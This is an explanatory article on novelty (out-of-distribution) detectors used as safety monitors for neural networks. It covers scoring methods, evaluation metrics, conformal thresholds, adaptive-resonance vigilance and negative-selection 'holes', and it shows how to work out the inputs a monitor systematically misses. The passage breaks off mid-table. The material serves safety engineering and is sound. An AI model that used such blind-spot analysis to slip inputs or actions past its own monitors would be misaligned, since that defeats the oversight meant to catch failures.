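# Blind spots of novelty detectors used as safety monitors for neural networks

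## What does a novelty detector do, and what is a blind spot?

A novelty detector runs alongside a neural network and checks whether each input resembles the network's training data. It gives each input a score, higher for less familiar inputs, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers add one because a trained classifier assigns every input to one of its classes, even when none of them fits. For example, a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of animal will label a teapot as one of those animals, sometimes with high confidence.

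Machine-learning papers mostly use the term out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which first appeared in 2017 according to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021). The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) traces the problem to earlier work on novelty detection and on open-set recognition, the task of classifying known kinds of object while rejecting unknown ones.

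Every practical novelty detector fails to flag some new inputs. Some of these misses happen by chance, but others recur with particular kinds of input, which are the detector's blind spots.

### One image, from camera to fallback

The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses the example of a car with a traffic-sign classifier. The camera delivers an image $x$. The classifier computes a number, called a logit, for each sign it can recognize, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Suppose the label "speed limit 50" has a probability of 0.97. Meanwhile, the detector computes a novelty score $s(x)$ and compares it with the threshold $\tau$. The car acts on the label if $s(x) \le \tau$; otherwise, it discards the label and a fallback takes over.

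The fallback depends on the vehicle. Yang and colleagues describe a warning followed by a handover to the human driver, and Hodge and colleagues add a safe strategy with reduced performance. For cars without a driver, *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) distinguishes between continuing to drive in a degraded mode and only reaching a minimum-risk condition. The detector's part is small but comes first, so an input it misses triggers no fallback.

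Real systems often chain several checks. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain built for an aircraft that locates the runway by camera. One check compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the landing approach in the specification. Another measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. The runway network runs only after these two checks. A third check then compares the network's internal values with the values it produced for correct detections in training.

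An input that belongs with the training data is *familiar*, and one that does not is *new*. A detector can therefore go wrong in two ways. It can accept a new input as familiar, which is a *miss*, or flag a familiar input as new, which is a *false alarm*. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. (Neither is the same thing as a wrong label: a network may happen to label a new input correctly, or get a familiar one wrong.)

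### New in what sense?

Researchers classify novelty by what has changed. Write $X$ for the inputs and $Y$ for their labels. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of the inputs, $P(X)$, changes while the labels keep their meaning. For example, the car might encounter a known sign at night after training on daytime pictures, or see it through a blurred lens. Under *semantic shift*, the set of labels changes, so $P(Y)$ changes along with $P(X)$. For example, the car might encounter a kind of sign that was not in its training data, so that none of its labels is correct. Hodge and colleagues point out that a vehicle may need to respond differently to a blurred sign and an unknown one, so using a single alarm for both loses useful information.

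Novel inputs also vary in how far they are from the training data. If a detector is trained on traffic signs, a photograph of a kitchen is *far*, while a foreign sign with a red border and a black pictogram is *near* because it shares most of its features with the training signs and differs only in a detail. The literature calls such near inputs near-OOD. Nearness is a matter of degree, so benchmark designers have to choose where to draw the line. One benchmark in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) sorts unseen categories into an "Easy" and a "Hard" set by how similar they are in meaning to the training classes.

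What a detector should flag depends on the task. A classifier may be shown a dog of a breed missing from its training photographs. If its classes are "dog" and "cat", it should label the animal "dog" and the detector should not flag it. If its classes are breeds, no label is correct and the detector should flag the photograph. Similarly, Yang and colleagues note that a hotdog detector should ideally treat French and American hotdogs as the same class. They also define OOD detection as finding inputs to which a model cannot generalise, or to which its designers do not want it to. On that definition, a medical classifier may rightly reject every scan that departs from its training distribution, even when the scan shows a disease included in its training data. Most research, however, counts only semantic shift as novelty.

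Novelty can also be judged against either the training data or the specification. Safety engineers write down an operational design domain, the conditions under which a system should work, and the training data may not match it. Hodge and colleagues give two examples for a car built for Europe. A Chinese traffic sign lies outside the design domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the network may never learn it from only a handful of training images. Training data can also include images from outside the domain. When Dario and colleagues checked a public set of runway images against their own specification, only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, about 64%, fell inside it. Had they trained on all of them, pictures of approaches that the aircraft should never fly would have counted as familiar.

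### The standard scores

Six scores recur throughout the field. The sign varies between papers, and many give familiar inputs the higher score. In the formulas below, a higher score always means a less familiar input. Let $f_k(x)$ be the logit for class $k$, $p(k \mid x)$ the softmax probability of that class, and $z = \phi(x)$ the feature vector, which is the list of numbers in the network's second-to-last layer.

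**Maximum softmax probability.** The simplest score reads the classifier's confidence in its top label:

$$s(x) = 1 - \max_k p(k \mid x)$$

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed a classifier's confidence, the highest probability it gives any class, as a baseline score for others to beat. The intuition is that a network spreads its probability more evenly across the classes when an input is unlike what it has learned. But the paper also reports that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. Real digits usually got even higher confidence: in about 90 of 100 random pairs of a digit and a noise image, the digit scored higher. Confidence is therefore useful for ranking inputs, but misleading as an estimate of the chance that the classifier is right.

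**Energy.** Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, went back to the logits:

$$s(x) = E(x) = -T \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

Here $T$ is a constant called the temperature, often 1. Energy is low when the network finds strong evidence for at least one class, and high when it finds little evidence for any. Softmax loses that overall strength, because it keeps only the differences between logits. With $T = 1$ the loss is easy to see:

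$$\log \max_k p(k \mid x) = E(x) + \max_k f_k(x)$$

The log of the softmax confidence is the sum of the energy and the largest logit. For familiar inputs the energy tends to fall and the largest logit tends to rise, so the two terms partly cancel. Liu and colleagues compare a photograph from the training distribution with a picture of a house number, a class that was not in the network's training data. The softmax confidences were 1.0 and 0.99, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11, far enough apart for a threshold to separate the two images.

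**Mahalanobis distance.** Other scores look at features instead of logits. The training images of each class $c$ form a cloud in feature space with a mean $\mu_c$, and the clouds share a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that records how far they spread in each direction. The score is the squared distance to the nearest cloud:

$$s(x) = \min_c\, (z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)$$

The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ expresses distance in units of the spread of familiar images, so a step counts for less in a direction where they vary a lot. The original version, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), adds a small perturbation to the input and then computes the distance at every layer.

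**Nearest-neighbour distance.** Class clouds need not be neat ellipsoids, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) drops that assumption. The method scales every feature vector to length one and measures the distance from the new vector to its $k$-th closest training vector:

$$s(x) = \lVert \bar z - \bar z_{(k)} \rVert_2, \qquad \bar z = z / \lVert z \rVert_2$$

An input counts as strange if even the training examples nearest to it are far away. The threshold is set using only familiar data. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) computes the same distance for all $n$ reference points, sorts the distances, and takes the value at position $n(1-\alpha)$ as the threshold. With $\alpha = 0.05$, about 95% of the reference points fall below it.

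**Reconstruction error.** An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. After practice on familiar images only, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so the score is the gap between the input and its rebuilt version $\hat x$:

$$s(x) = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2^2$$

Hodge and colleagues note that this is less accurate for inputs on the boundary of the training distribution, where near-familiar inputs tend to lie.

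**Likelihood.** A generative model estimates how probable each possible input is under the training distribution. The score takes that estimate at its word and treats improbable inputs as new:

$$s(x) = -\log p_\theta(x)$$

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, observe that the chance of an input being new depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{new})/p(x)$, and a model of the training data supplies only the denominator. In their one-dimensional example, familiar points cluster around 0 and new points around 2, both with the same spread. An accurate model centred on 0 scores −2 and 2 as equally strange. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, ranks points by how far right they lie, which is the best possible ranking for this pair of distributions.

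All six are *learned monitors*, meaning that the score comes from a trained network, either the classifier itself or a second model. Using the classifier's own logits or features adds little computation, but Hodge and colleagues warn that the detector's performance then depends closely on the classifier's.

### Two grades for a detector

To compare detectors, researchers mostly report two numbers. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, has a plain reading. Draw one new input and one familiar input at random. Then

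$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\big(s(x_{\text{new}}) > s(x_{\text{familiar}})\big)$$

Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1, though many papers report percentages. The measure can be computed without choosing a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel show that swapping which group is called "positive" doesn't change the result, as long as the sign of the score is flipped too.

A deployed detector does need a threshold, and the other number fixes one. Set $\tau_{95}$ so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, which fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%. The *miss rate at 95% acceptance* is the share of new inputs that pass too:

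$$\Pr\big(s(x_{\text{new}}) \le \tau_{95}\big)$$

Papers report this as FPR95 or "FPR at 95% TPR", where FPR stands for *false positive rate*. The name can mislead, because a false positive in this literature is normally a miss rather than a false alarm. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) explain the convention in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. Familiar images are the positives, so a false positive is a new image that the detector takes for a familiar one.

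A detector can do well on one of the two grades and poorly on the other. Liang and colleagues tested the softmax score on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with cropped images from another collection as the new inputs. The AUROC was 95.3%, but the miss rate at 95% acceptance was 34.7%, so the detector accepted about one new image in three. The two grades can also rank detectors differently. When Liu and colleagues used pictures of textures as the new inputs, switching from softmax to energy cut the miss rate from 59.3% to 52.8% but also lowered the AUROC from 88.5% to 85.2%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, so the miss rate is usually more informative for a safety monitor.

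### Bad luck and blind spots

Both grades are averages over a test set, so they don't show whether the misses are scattered or concentrated on certain kinds of input. Suppose a detector misses a third of unknown signs. If the misses are independent from one camera frame to the next, the chance that an unknown sign gets past the detector in ten frames in a row is $(1/3)^{10}$, or about one in 59,000. If the detector instead always catches two thirds of the *kinds* of unknown sign and never catches the rest, the miss rate is the same. But a sign of a missed kind then gets past the detector in all ten frames, and in every other car with the same software.

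The second detector has a blind spot: a set of new inputs that it misses systematically, and that someone can describe in advance without testing each member. The simple image check in the runway system shows how plain such a description can be. It looks at brightness, saturation, entropy and edges, so it accepts any picture with ordinary values on all four, whatever the picture shows. A motorway would pass on those terms. (Dario and colleagues chose the check as a simple illustration, and they say that catching new content takes methods able to interpret the image.)

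Learned monitors have the same sort of blind spots, but these are harder to describe. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. One could have guessed this from the list of classes, because nothing in the training rewarded the network for learning to tell dogs from cats.

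People find other blind spots only when they break a benchmark into its parts. With a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, Li and colleagues found that logit-based scores did no better than chance on one class of texture images, labelled "Striped". This failure would be hard to predict from the list of ImageNet classes, but once it is known, people can expect it with other striped images.

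## How do thresholds and vigilance decide what counts as new?

A novelty score only ranks inputs. Someone still has to choose the cutoff between familiar and new, usually without having seen the new inputs that matter. Most detectors use a fixed threshold on the score. An older family of networks, based on adaptive resonance theory, uses a setting called vigilance, which also affects what the network learns.

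### Two bell curves and a cut

Suppose the scores of familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of some kind of new input follow the same bell curve, shifted up by a distance $d$. A small $d$ stands for near-familiar inputs and a large $d$ for far ones. To accept 95% of familiar inputs, an engineer puts the threshold at 1.645, because 95% of the familiar curve lies below that value. The detector misses a new input whenever its score also falls below 1.645, so

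$$\text{miss rate} = \Phi(1.645 - d), \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. The AUROC formula holds because the difference between a random new score and a random familiar score has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, and AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive.

| Shift $d$ | AUROC | Misses at 90% acceptance | Misses at 95% acceptance | Misses at 99% acceptance |
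|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 61% | 74% | 91% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 24% | 36% | 63% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 4% | 9% | 25% |

This detector has an AUROC of 0.92, but it misses more than a third of new inputs when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. AUROC is the average share of familiar inputs that a new input outscores. A new input with a score of 1.5 outscores 93% of familiar inputs, so it contributes 0.93 out of a possible 1 to that average, but it is still below the threshold and raises no alarm.

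Lowering the threshold catches more new inputs but also causes more false alarms. To catch 95% of the new inputs at $d = 2$, the engineer has to lower it to 0.355, and then 36% of familiar inputs set off the alarm. With a camera that takes ten pictures a second, that is three or four false alarms every second. Even the usual 5% false-alarm rate produces one every two seconds.

A mixed test set can almost completely hide a detector's misses on new inputs that are close to familiar ones. If 90% of the new inputs are far away ($d = 4$) and 10% are near ($d = 1$), the AUROC is 0.97, and a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs gives an overall miss rate of 8%, but the detector misses 74% of the near inputs.

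Real scores can separate new inputs from familiar ones less well than this model predicts. The softmax detector that Liang and colleagues tested missed 34.7% of new images, whereas two equal bell curves with the same AUROC would give a miss rate of about 23%. The real curves must overlap more around the threshold, either because some new images score unusually low or because some familiar ones score unusually high. At $d = 0$, where new inputs score exactly like familiar ones, no threshold can separate them.

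### Calibrating on familiar data

Engineers don't know the true distribution of familiar scores, so they estimate the threshold from familiar examples that they kept out of training. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, turn this habit into a statistical test with a guarantee. They train the score on one part of the familiar data, then compute it for $n$ further familiar examples $X_1, \dots, X_n$, the calibration set. An incoming input $x$ gets the *conformal p-value*

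$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(X_i) \ge s(x)\}}{n + 1}$$

which is roughly the share of familiar examples that look at least as strange as $x$. (Bates and colleagues give strange inputs low scores, so their inequality points the other way.) With 999 calibration images and a level of 5%, the detector raises an alarm when at most 49 of those images score as high as $x$.

If $x$ is familiar, then $\Pr(p(x) \le t) \le t$ for every $t$ between 0 and 1. This is because a familiar $x$ is another draw from the source of the calibration examples, so its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking and lands in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. The bound holds even if the scores are not normally distributed or the network is badly trained.

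The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the familiar inputs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them would leave their joint distribution unchanged. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, uses the same kind of p-value and cites extensions for covariate shift. Without such an extension, if engineers calibrate a car's detector on daytime pictures, the guarantee no longer holds at dusk, even if the car encounters only the types of signs it was trained on.

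The guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and an engineer has just one. At the 5% level, the false-alarm rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points if each set has 99 images, and about 0.7 points if each has 999. Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values that hold for a given calibration set with a probability the user chooses, say 90%, and for all levels $t$ at once. They found that this stronger guarantee sometimes reduces power, so the detector misses more novel inputs.

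Pooling evidence from many inputs can also raise the false-alarm rate. An engineer might combine the p-values from a batch into one test of whether anything in it is new. Fisher's combination test, a standard way to do this, assumes the p-values are independent, but these all depend on the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues prove that, for large samples with three test inputs per calibration example, a test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%. Adjusting the test's critical value corrects this.

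These results limit false alarms but not misses, because the guarantee covers only familiar inputs and its proof uses nothing about new ones. A detector that ignores the input and draws its score at random would still satisfy the conformal guarantee by flagging 5% of familiar inputs. It would also flag 5% of new inputs and miss the other 95%. Similarly, the Mahalanobis detector that Li and colleagues tested on dogs would still miss most of them even if it were perfectly calibrated.

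Tighter control of false alarms can make a detector miss many more new inputs. Suppose one input in a thousand is new, with $d = 3$. At the 5% level the detector catches 91% of the new inputs, but fewer than 2% of its alarms are real, because familiar inputs are so much more common. For people who have to review each alarm, Bates and colleagues suggest controlling the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of familiar inputs among those flagged. They prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls this rate, on average, when used with conformal p-values. The procedure sorts the p-values of a batch of $m$ inputs and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $kq/m$, where $q$ is the rate the user tolerates. It then flags the inputs with the $k$ smallest p-values.

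With $m = 1{,}000$ and $q = 10\%$, a lone new input typically needs a p-value of 0.0001 or less. With $n$ calibration examples, a conformal p-value cannot go below $1/(n+1)$, so this takes at least 9,999 examples. In the bell-curve model, the threshold rises to 3.72 and the miss rate rises from 9% to 76%. That is a bad trade for a safety monitor, although a reviewer may well prefer the resulting list of alarms.

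### Adaptive resonance, step by step

Stephen Grossberg introduced adaptive resonance theory (ART) in 1976 to explain how a brain can learn new things quickly without overwriting what it already knows. Engineers know it mainly as a family of networks that sort inputs into categories. *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications* (Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch, 2019) describes the cycle that the basic networks share. Each category holds a stored pattern, and when no pattern fits an input well enough, the network starts a new category. That event can serve as a novelty alarm.

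Vigilance, a number $\rho$ between 0 and 1, sets how well an input must match a stored pattern. The input $I$ lists which features are present (1) and which are absent (0), and $|I|$ is the number of 1s. The stored pattern of category $j$ is $w_j$, and $I \wedge w_j$ marks the features present in both.

1. The network computes an activation for every category and picks the highest. In the widely used version named Fuzzy ART, the activation is $T_j = |I \wedge w_j| / (\alpha + |w_j|)$, with $\alpha$ a positive constant, usually small. Dividing by the size of the stored pattern favours small, specific patterns.
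2. The winning category $J$ feeds its stored pattern back to the input layer as an expectation. Only the features that the pattern confirms stay active, so the remaining activity is $|I \wedge w_J|$.
3. The network accepts the input if $|I \wedge w_J| \ge \rho\,|I|$. This state is *resonance*. Otherwise there is a *reset*: the network switches the winner off and returns to the first step with the remaining categories.
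4. After resonance the category learns. In the fastest setting it keeps only the features it shares with the input, so $w_J$ becomes $I \wedge w_J$. If every category fails the test, the input itself becomes the stored pattern of a new category.

An input therefore counts as new only if no stored pattern matches it closely enough. The choice in the first step can't change whether the input counts as new, because the search continues until some category passes or none remain. But it determines which category learns from the input, so it affects what the network accepts later.

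Grossberg (2020), in *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence*, illustrates the effect of vigilance with an older simulation he ran with Gail Carpenter. They fed images of the first 20 letters of the alphabet into ART 1, the original version for binary inputs. At a vigilance of $\rho = 0.5$, the network sorted the letters into four categories and put A, B, C and D in the same one. At $\rho = 0.8$, it formed nine categories and no longer grouped C with A and B. Higher vigilance made the categories narrower, and more inputs counted as new.

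### When something is missing

The test in step 3 compares the confirmed features with the size of the *input*, so features that the stored pattern has but the input lacks don't affect the result.

Suppose the letters E and F are drawn on a grid three pixels wide and five high. E takes 11 pixels, and F takes 9 because it lacks the last two pixels of E's bottom bar. If the network has stored E and then receives F, the stored pattern contains all 9 of F's pixels, so the match is $9/9 = 1$ and F passes at any vigilance, even $\rho = 1$. A single lit pixel in the corner also matches the stored E perfectly. If the network has stored F and then receives E, the stored pattern contains only 9 of E's 11 pixels, so the match is $9/11 \approx 0.82$ and the network rejects E at a vigilance of 0.9.

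Grossberg uses the letters E and F as an example of a small difference that high vigilance can detect. By his own inequality, it can detect the difference when E arrives after F, but not when F arrives after E. This asymmetry matters for a monitor because a missing part is a common kind of fault, such as a dead sensor or a machine part without one of its screws.

The usual repair is *complement coding*. The network receives each feature twice, once as $a$ and once as $1 - a$, so that absent features count toward the match as well as present ones. With $m$ original features, $|I|$ now equals $m$ for every input. For a category that has learned a single example, the match is the share of features on which input and pattern agree. E and F agree on 13 of 15 pixels, so the match is 0.87 whichever letter is stored, and $\rho = 0.9$ catches the difference in both cases. The single-pixel image agrees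 with E on only 5 of 15 pixels.

### How much one stored pattern accepts

With complement coding, 20 binary features and a vigilance of $\rho = 0.9$, an input must agree with a category's single stored example on at least 18 features. Besides the example itself, the category accepts the 20 patterns that differ from it in one feature and the $\binom{20}{2} = 190$ that differ in two. Any of these 210 patterns could be a miss, because each feature counts for one twentieth of the match whether it is trivial or decisive.

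Now let the category learn one of the two-feature variants. It keeps only what the two examples share, so the two features on which they differ drop out of the stored pattern, both as present and as absent. The remaining 18 can contribute at most $18/20 = 0.9$ to the match, which means that all of them must agree. The two lost features can take any value. The category therefore accepts $2 \times 2 = 4$ patterns in total, compared with 211 a moment earlier. (Had it learned a one-feature variant instead, it would accept 40.)

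Learning a second example has made the category less tolerant, even though $\rho$ is unchanged. Brito da Silva and colleagues describe a complement-coded category as a box in feature space that grows just enough to enclose each example it learns. Vigilance caps the box's size, summed over all features, at $m(1-\rho)$, which is 2 here. A new category is a single point, so it accepts anything within a total distance of 2. Each variant it learns enlarges the box and leaves less room for growth. Once the box reaches its full size, the category accepts only what lies inside it.

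With graded features, the distance is the sum of the differences across all features. A newly created category in the same example therefore accepts both an input with two features completely flipped and one with all twenty shifted by 0.1.

What the network accepts therefore depends on the order of training as well as on $\rho$. For example, if the network stores a pattern A and then receives a variant of it, B, with features 1 and 2 changed, the category absorbs B and then rejects C, a variant of A with features 3 and 4 changed. If C comes before B, the category absorbs C and rejects B instead. Brito da Silva and colleagues list this order dependence among the field's open problems, along with how to adapt the vigilance value.

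### Raising vigilance after a mistake

Some ART networks learn from labelled examples and can adjust vigilance by themselves. *Deep ARTMAP* (Melton, Brito da Silva and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the standard model, ARTMAP. One ART module sorts the inputs, and a map links each of its categories to a label, or to a category in a second module that sorts the desired answers. If the winning category leads to the wrong answer, a procedure called *match tracking* raises the vigilance until that category fails the test, and the search continues.

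*Acetylcholine Neuromodulation in Normal and Abnormal Learning and Memory* (Grossberg, 2017) gives the example of a viewer who mistakes a fox for a dog. Suppose the fox matches the stored dog pattern on 18 of 20 features and vigilance starts at 0.9. The match of 0.9 meets the vigilance level, so the network classifies the fox as a dog. Because the correct label is "fox", vigilance rises to just above 0.9, which resets the dog category. The network then finds another category that fits or starts one for foxes. Vigilance rises only enough to correct the error, so categories stay as general as the labels allow. In the standard algorithm, vigilance returns to its starting value before the next input.

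Match tracking improves the labels, but it doesn't make the network flag more unfamiliar inputs, and can make it flag fewer. Without a label, the dog category would absorb the fox and then accept 4 patterns. With match tracking, the dog pattern stays as it was and the fox gets its own category, so the network can tell dogs from foxes. Each category accepts 211 patterns at the starting vigilance, and the two sets share 40, so together they accept 382, nearly a hundred times as many as the single category would.

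The procedure also requires someone to supply the right answer. In operation, nobody corrects a monitor that wrongly accepts a new input, so its vigilance does not change.

### Vigilance on the production line

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Online unsupervised industrial anomaly detection with adaptive resonance patch prototype memory*, tested a range of vigilance values for finding defects in photographs of manufactured goods. Their main dataset, MVTec AD, covers 15 kinds of object and surface, with 3,629 defect-free training images and 1,725 test images. A frozen deep network, pretrained on ImageNet, turns small patches of each image into feature vectors at three of its layers. Three Fuzzy ART networks, one per layer, sort the vectors from the defect-free images into categories.

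Vigilance, $\rho$, controls only how finely this memory divides up what is normal. For each patch of a test image, the detector finds the best-fitting category and computes the Mahalanobis distance using the mean and covariance of that category's training patches. It adds the distances from the three layers to score each patch, and uses the highest patch score as the image's score. An ordinary threshold on that score still decides whether to raise an alarm.

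The method reached an average AUROC of 99.4% for whole images, against 99.1% for PatchCore, an established method that stores a selection of normal patches. Zhu and colleagues took the PatchCore figure from its original publication and did not rerun the method. They also chose $\rho$ separately for each category to get the best performance, from 0.10 for bottles to 0.80 for carpets. Measuring performance requires defective images, which MVTec AD has only in its test set, so they seem to have used test data to choose $\rho$. The lead of 0.3 points is small enough for this tuning to matter, and a factory that hasn't yet seen a defect couldn't tune $\rho$ this way.

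When they varied $\rho$ from 0.1 to 1.0 on pictures of screws, performance stayed high up to 0.7 and then fell considerably. Most categories did best, or nearly so, between 0.3 and 0.7. A further experiment used much stricter values and recorded how the memory grew:

| Category | $\rho$ | Image AUROC (%) | Stored patterns | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 0.95 | 100.0 | 4,116 | 10.7 |
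| Bottle | 0.97 | 100.0 | 5,646 | 14.9 |
| Bottle | 0.98 | 100.0 | 31,148 | 84.2 |
| Grid | 0.95 | 98.5 | 4,999 | 12.5 |
| Grid | 0.97 | 98.5 | 15,873 | 43.1 |
| Grid | 0.98 | 88.0 | 73,454 | 206.3 |
| Screw | 0.95 | 90.8 | 4,884 | 12.5 |
| Screw | 0.97 | 97.5 | 26,844 | 63.6 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that moderate vigilance gives the best balance, and that very high vigilance breaks the normal patterns into too many fragments. They add that a category with very few patches gives an unreliable covariance, which would make the distances unreliable too. The grid results fit their conclusion. When vigilance rose from 0.97 to 0.98, the number of stored patterns more than quadrupled and the AUROC dropped by over ten points. The screw results fit less well, because their AUROC rose from 90.8% to 97.5% as vigilance increased, ending slightly above the 96.7% that the main experiment reached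 with $\rho = 0.35$.

The wide range of harmless $\rho$ values may exist because patches rarely fail the vigilance test, rather than because the method is robust. The memory starts with 4,116 stored patterns, one for each patch position in the three layers, and training on bottles at $\rho = 0.95$ added none. If patches rarely fail the test at 0.95, they will rarely fail it at 0.3 either, so changing $\rho$ between those values would have little effect. This is a guess, since the two experiments used somewhat different set-ups, but it would explain why the curve is flat at the low end and erratic near 1.

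Screws are also a real example of how a high AUROC can hide misses. The detector's AUROC for locating defects pixel by pixel was 99.3%, but at the threshold Zhu and colleagues used, its recall for the defective class was 53.4%. That recall figure appears to count pixels, and if so, the detector missed nearly half of the defective area.

### Is vigilance just another threshold?

Once a network has stopped learning, vigilance works much like a detector's threshold. With complement coding and one example per category, accepting an input when its match is at least $\rho$ is the same as accepting it when its distance to some stored example is at most $m(1-\rho)$, where distance is the sum of absolute feature differences. This makes the network a nearest-neighbour detector with a fixed threshold. Engineers usually choose a detector's threshold for the false-alarm rate it gives on familiar data,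 whereas $\rho$ is a share of features and implies no particular false-alarm rate. But an engineer could freeze the network, compute the best match for each of a set of held-out familiar inputs, and pick $\rho$ so that 95% of them pass. The conformal guarantee would then apply to false alarms but, as usual, not to misses.

A threshold on a deep network's score is applied after training and doesn't change the network, whereas vigilance is applied to every training example. Vigilance determines whether an existing category may change, and therefore which patterns later inputs have to match.

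Grossberg goes further and argues that backpropagation, the error-correcting procedure behind nearly all deep networks, produces plain feedforward filters with no "orienting system". This is his name for the part of an ART network that compares the matched features with the whole input and triggers a reset. He concludes that, without it, these filters "cannot compute a parameter like vigilance in an elegant way".

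This is true of a bare classifier, which has no stored expectation to compare with the input and no step in training that could reject an example as too strange. But it goes too far as a claim about all networks trained by backpropagation. An autoencoder is trained that way, and a threshold on its reconstruction error comes close to a top-down match with a vigilance test. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores also compare an input with a record of familiar ones, though only after training. The detector that Zhu and colleagues built combines the two approaches by taking features from a network trained by backpropagation and using ART for the memory.

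Only the part of the claim about learning holds up. None of these additions makes a deep network set aside a poorly matching example and start a separate category for it, and a threshold that stays fixed after calibration has no equivalent of match tracking. But Grossberg only compares designs and doesn't test whether ART networks miss fewer new inputs than deep detectors do. In the twenty-feature example, a network with a vigilance of 0.9 still accepts 210 unfamiliar patterns as matches for a freshly stored one.

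## Can a detector's blind spot be worked out exactly?

Counting those 210 patterns was easy because the features are binary and the matching rule is simple. The same kind of count is possible for two complete novelty detectors from computer security, negative selection and stide. Both date from the 1990s, and neither is state of the art. The training data and one setting determine their blind spots, so anyone who knows both can work out exactly which new inputs the detectors will never flag.

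### Deleting whatever matches the familiar

Negative selection copies a step in the immune system. The thymus produces T-cells with more or less random receptors and destroys those that bind to the body's own proteins, so the survivors react only to foreign material. *An Immunological Approach to Change Detection* (D'haeseleer, Forrest and Helman, 1996) applies this idea to computer files and activity logs. The familiar data is cut into strings of $l$ bits, called "self". A program generates random strings of the same length, deletes any that match a self string, and keeps the rest as *detector strings*. If an incoming string matches any detector string, the program raises an alarm.

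The matching has to be loose because a detector string that matched only itself would cover just one of the $2^l$ possible strings. Under the *r-contiguous rule*, two strings match if they have the same bits in at least $r$ neighbouring positions. A smaller $r$ lets each detector string cover more strings.

Take strings of four bits, $r = 2$, and two self strings, 0011 and 1010. A detector string must not share any neighbouring pair of bits with either of them in the same place:

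| Positions | Pairs in the self strings | Pairs left for detector strings |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 00, 10 | 01, 11 |
| 2–3 | 01 | 00, 10, 11 |
| 3–4 | 11, 10 | 00, 01 |

The first row forces the second bit to be 1, and the last row forces the third bit to be 0. This leaves only four detector strings: 0100, 0101, 1100 and 1101.

These four match 12 of the 14 new strings, all except 0010 and 1011. The string 0010 consists of the pairs 00, 01 and 10. The self string 0011 has the first two pairs in the same positions, and the self string 1010 has the third. Any random string that matches 0010 also matches one of these self strings, so the program deletes it. The same is true of 1011. Generating more random strings will not help detect either one. D'haeseleer and colleagues call undetectable strings like these *holes*.

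Their paper gives a general way to make holes, which is to take two self strings that agree on $r-1$ neighbouring positions and swap the bits that follow those positions. Any $r$ neighbouring bits in a resulting string come entirely from one of the two original strings, because $r$ bits are too few to reach both sides of the shared section. In the example, 0011 and 1010 share the 0 in position 2, and swapping what follows it gives 0010 and 1011.

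Some holes are not recombinations of familiar parts. Suppose the self strings are 010 and 110, again with $r = 2$. The string 011 has a new part, because neither self string ends in 11. But the only detector strings that end in 11 are 011 and 111, and their first two bits match those of 010 and 110 respectively. The program deletes both, so 011 is a hole. The new part can't be detected on its own because a detector string has to fill all $l$ positions. A later variant uses "r-chunk" detectors, which specify only $r$ neighbouring positions. It would flag 011, and its only holes are recombinations of familiar parts.

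### Too few detector strings, or none possible

Negative selection can miss a new string because the program hasn't generated a detector string that covers it, or because no such detector string can exist, in which case the new string is called a hole. If a random string and a random detector string match with probability $P_m$, then $N$ independent detector strings miss a share of about $(1-P_m)^N$ of new strings. That share shrinks quickly as $N$ grows, so more computing power can reduce the first kind of miss. Holes set a minimum miss rate that more detector strings can't lower.

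D'haeseleer and colleagues calculated the floor for randomly generated files. This is what they found for 250 self strings of 16 bits, where a "complete" set covers everything that any detector string could cover (the percentages follow from their counts):

| $r$ | Detector strings in a complete set | Holes | Share of new strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 793 | 634 | 1% |
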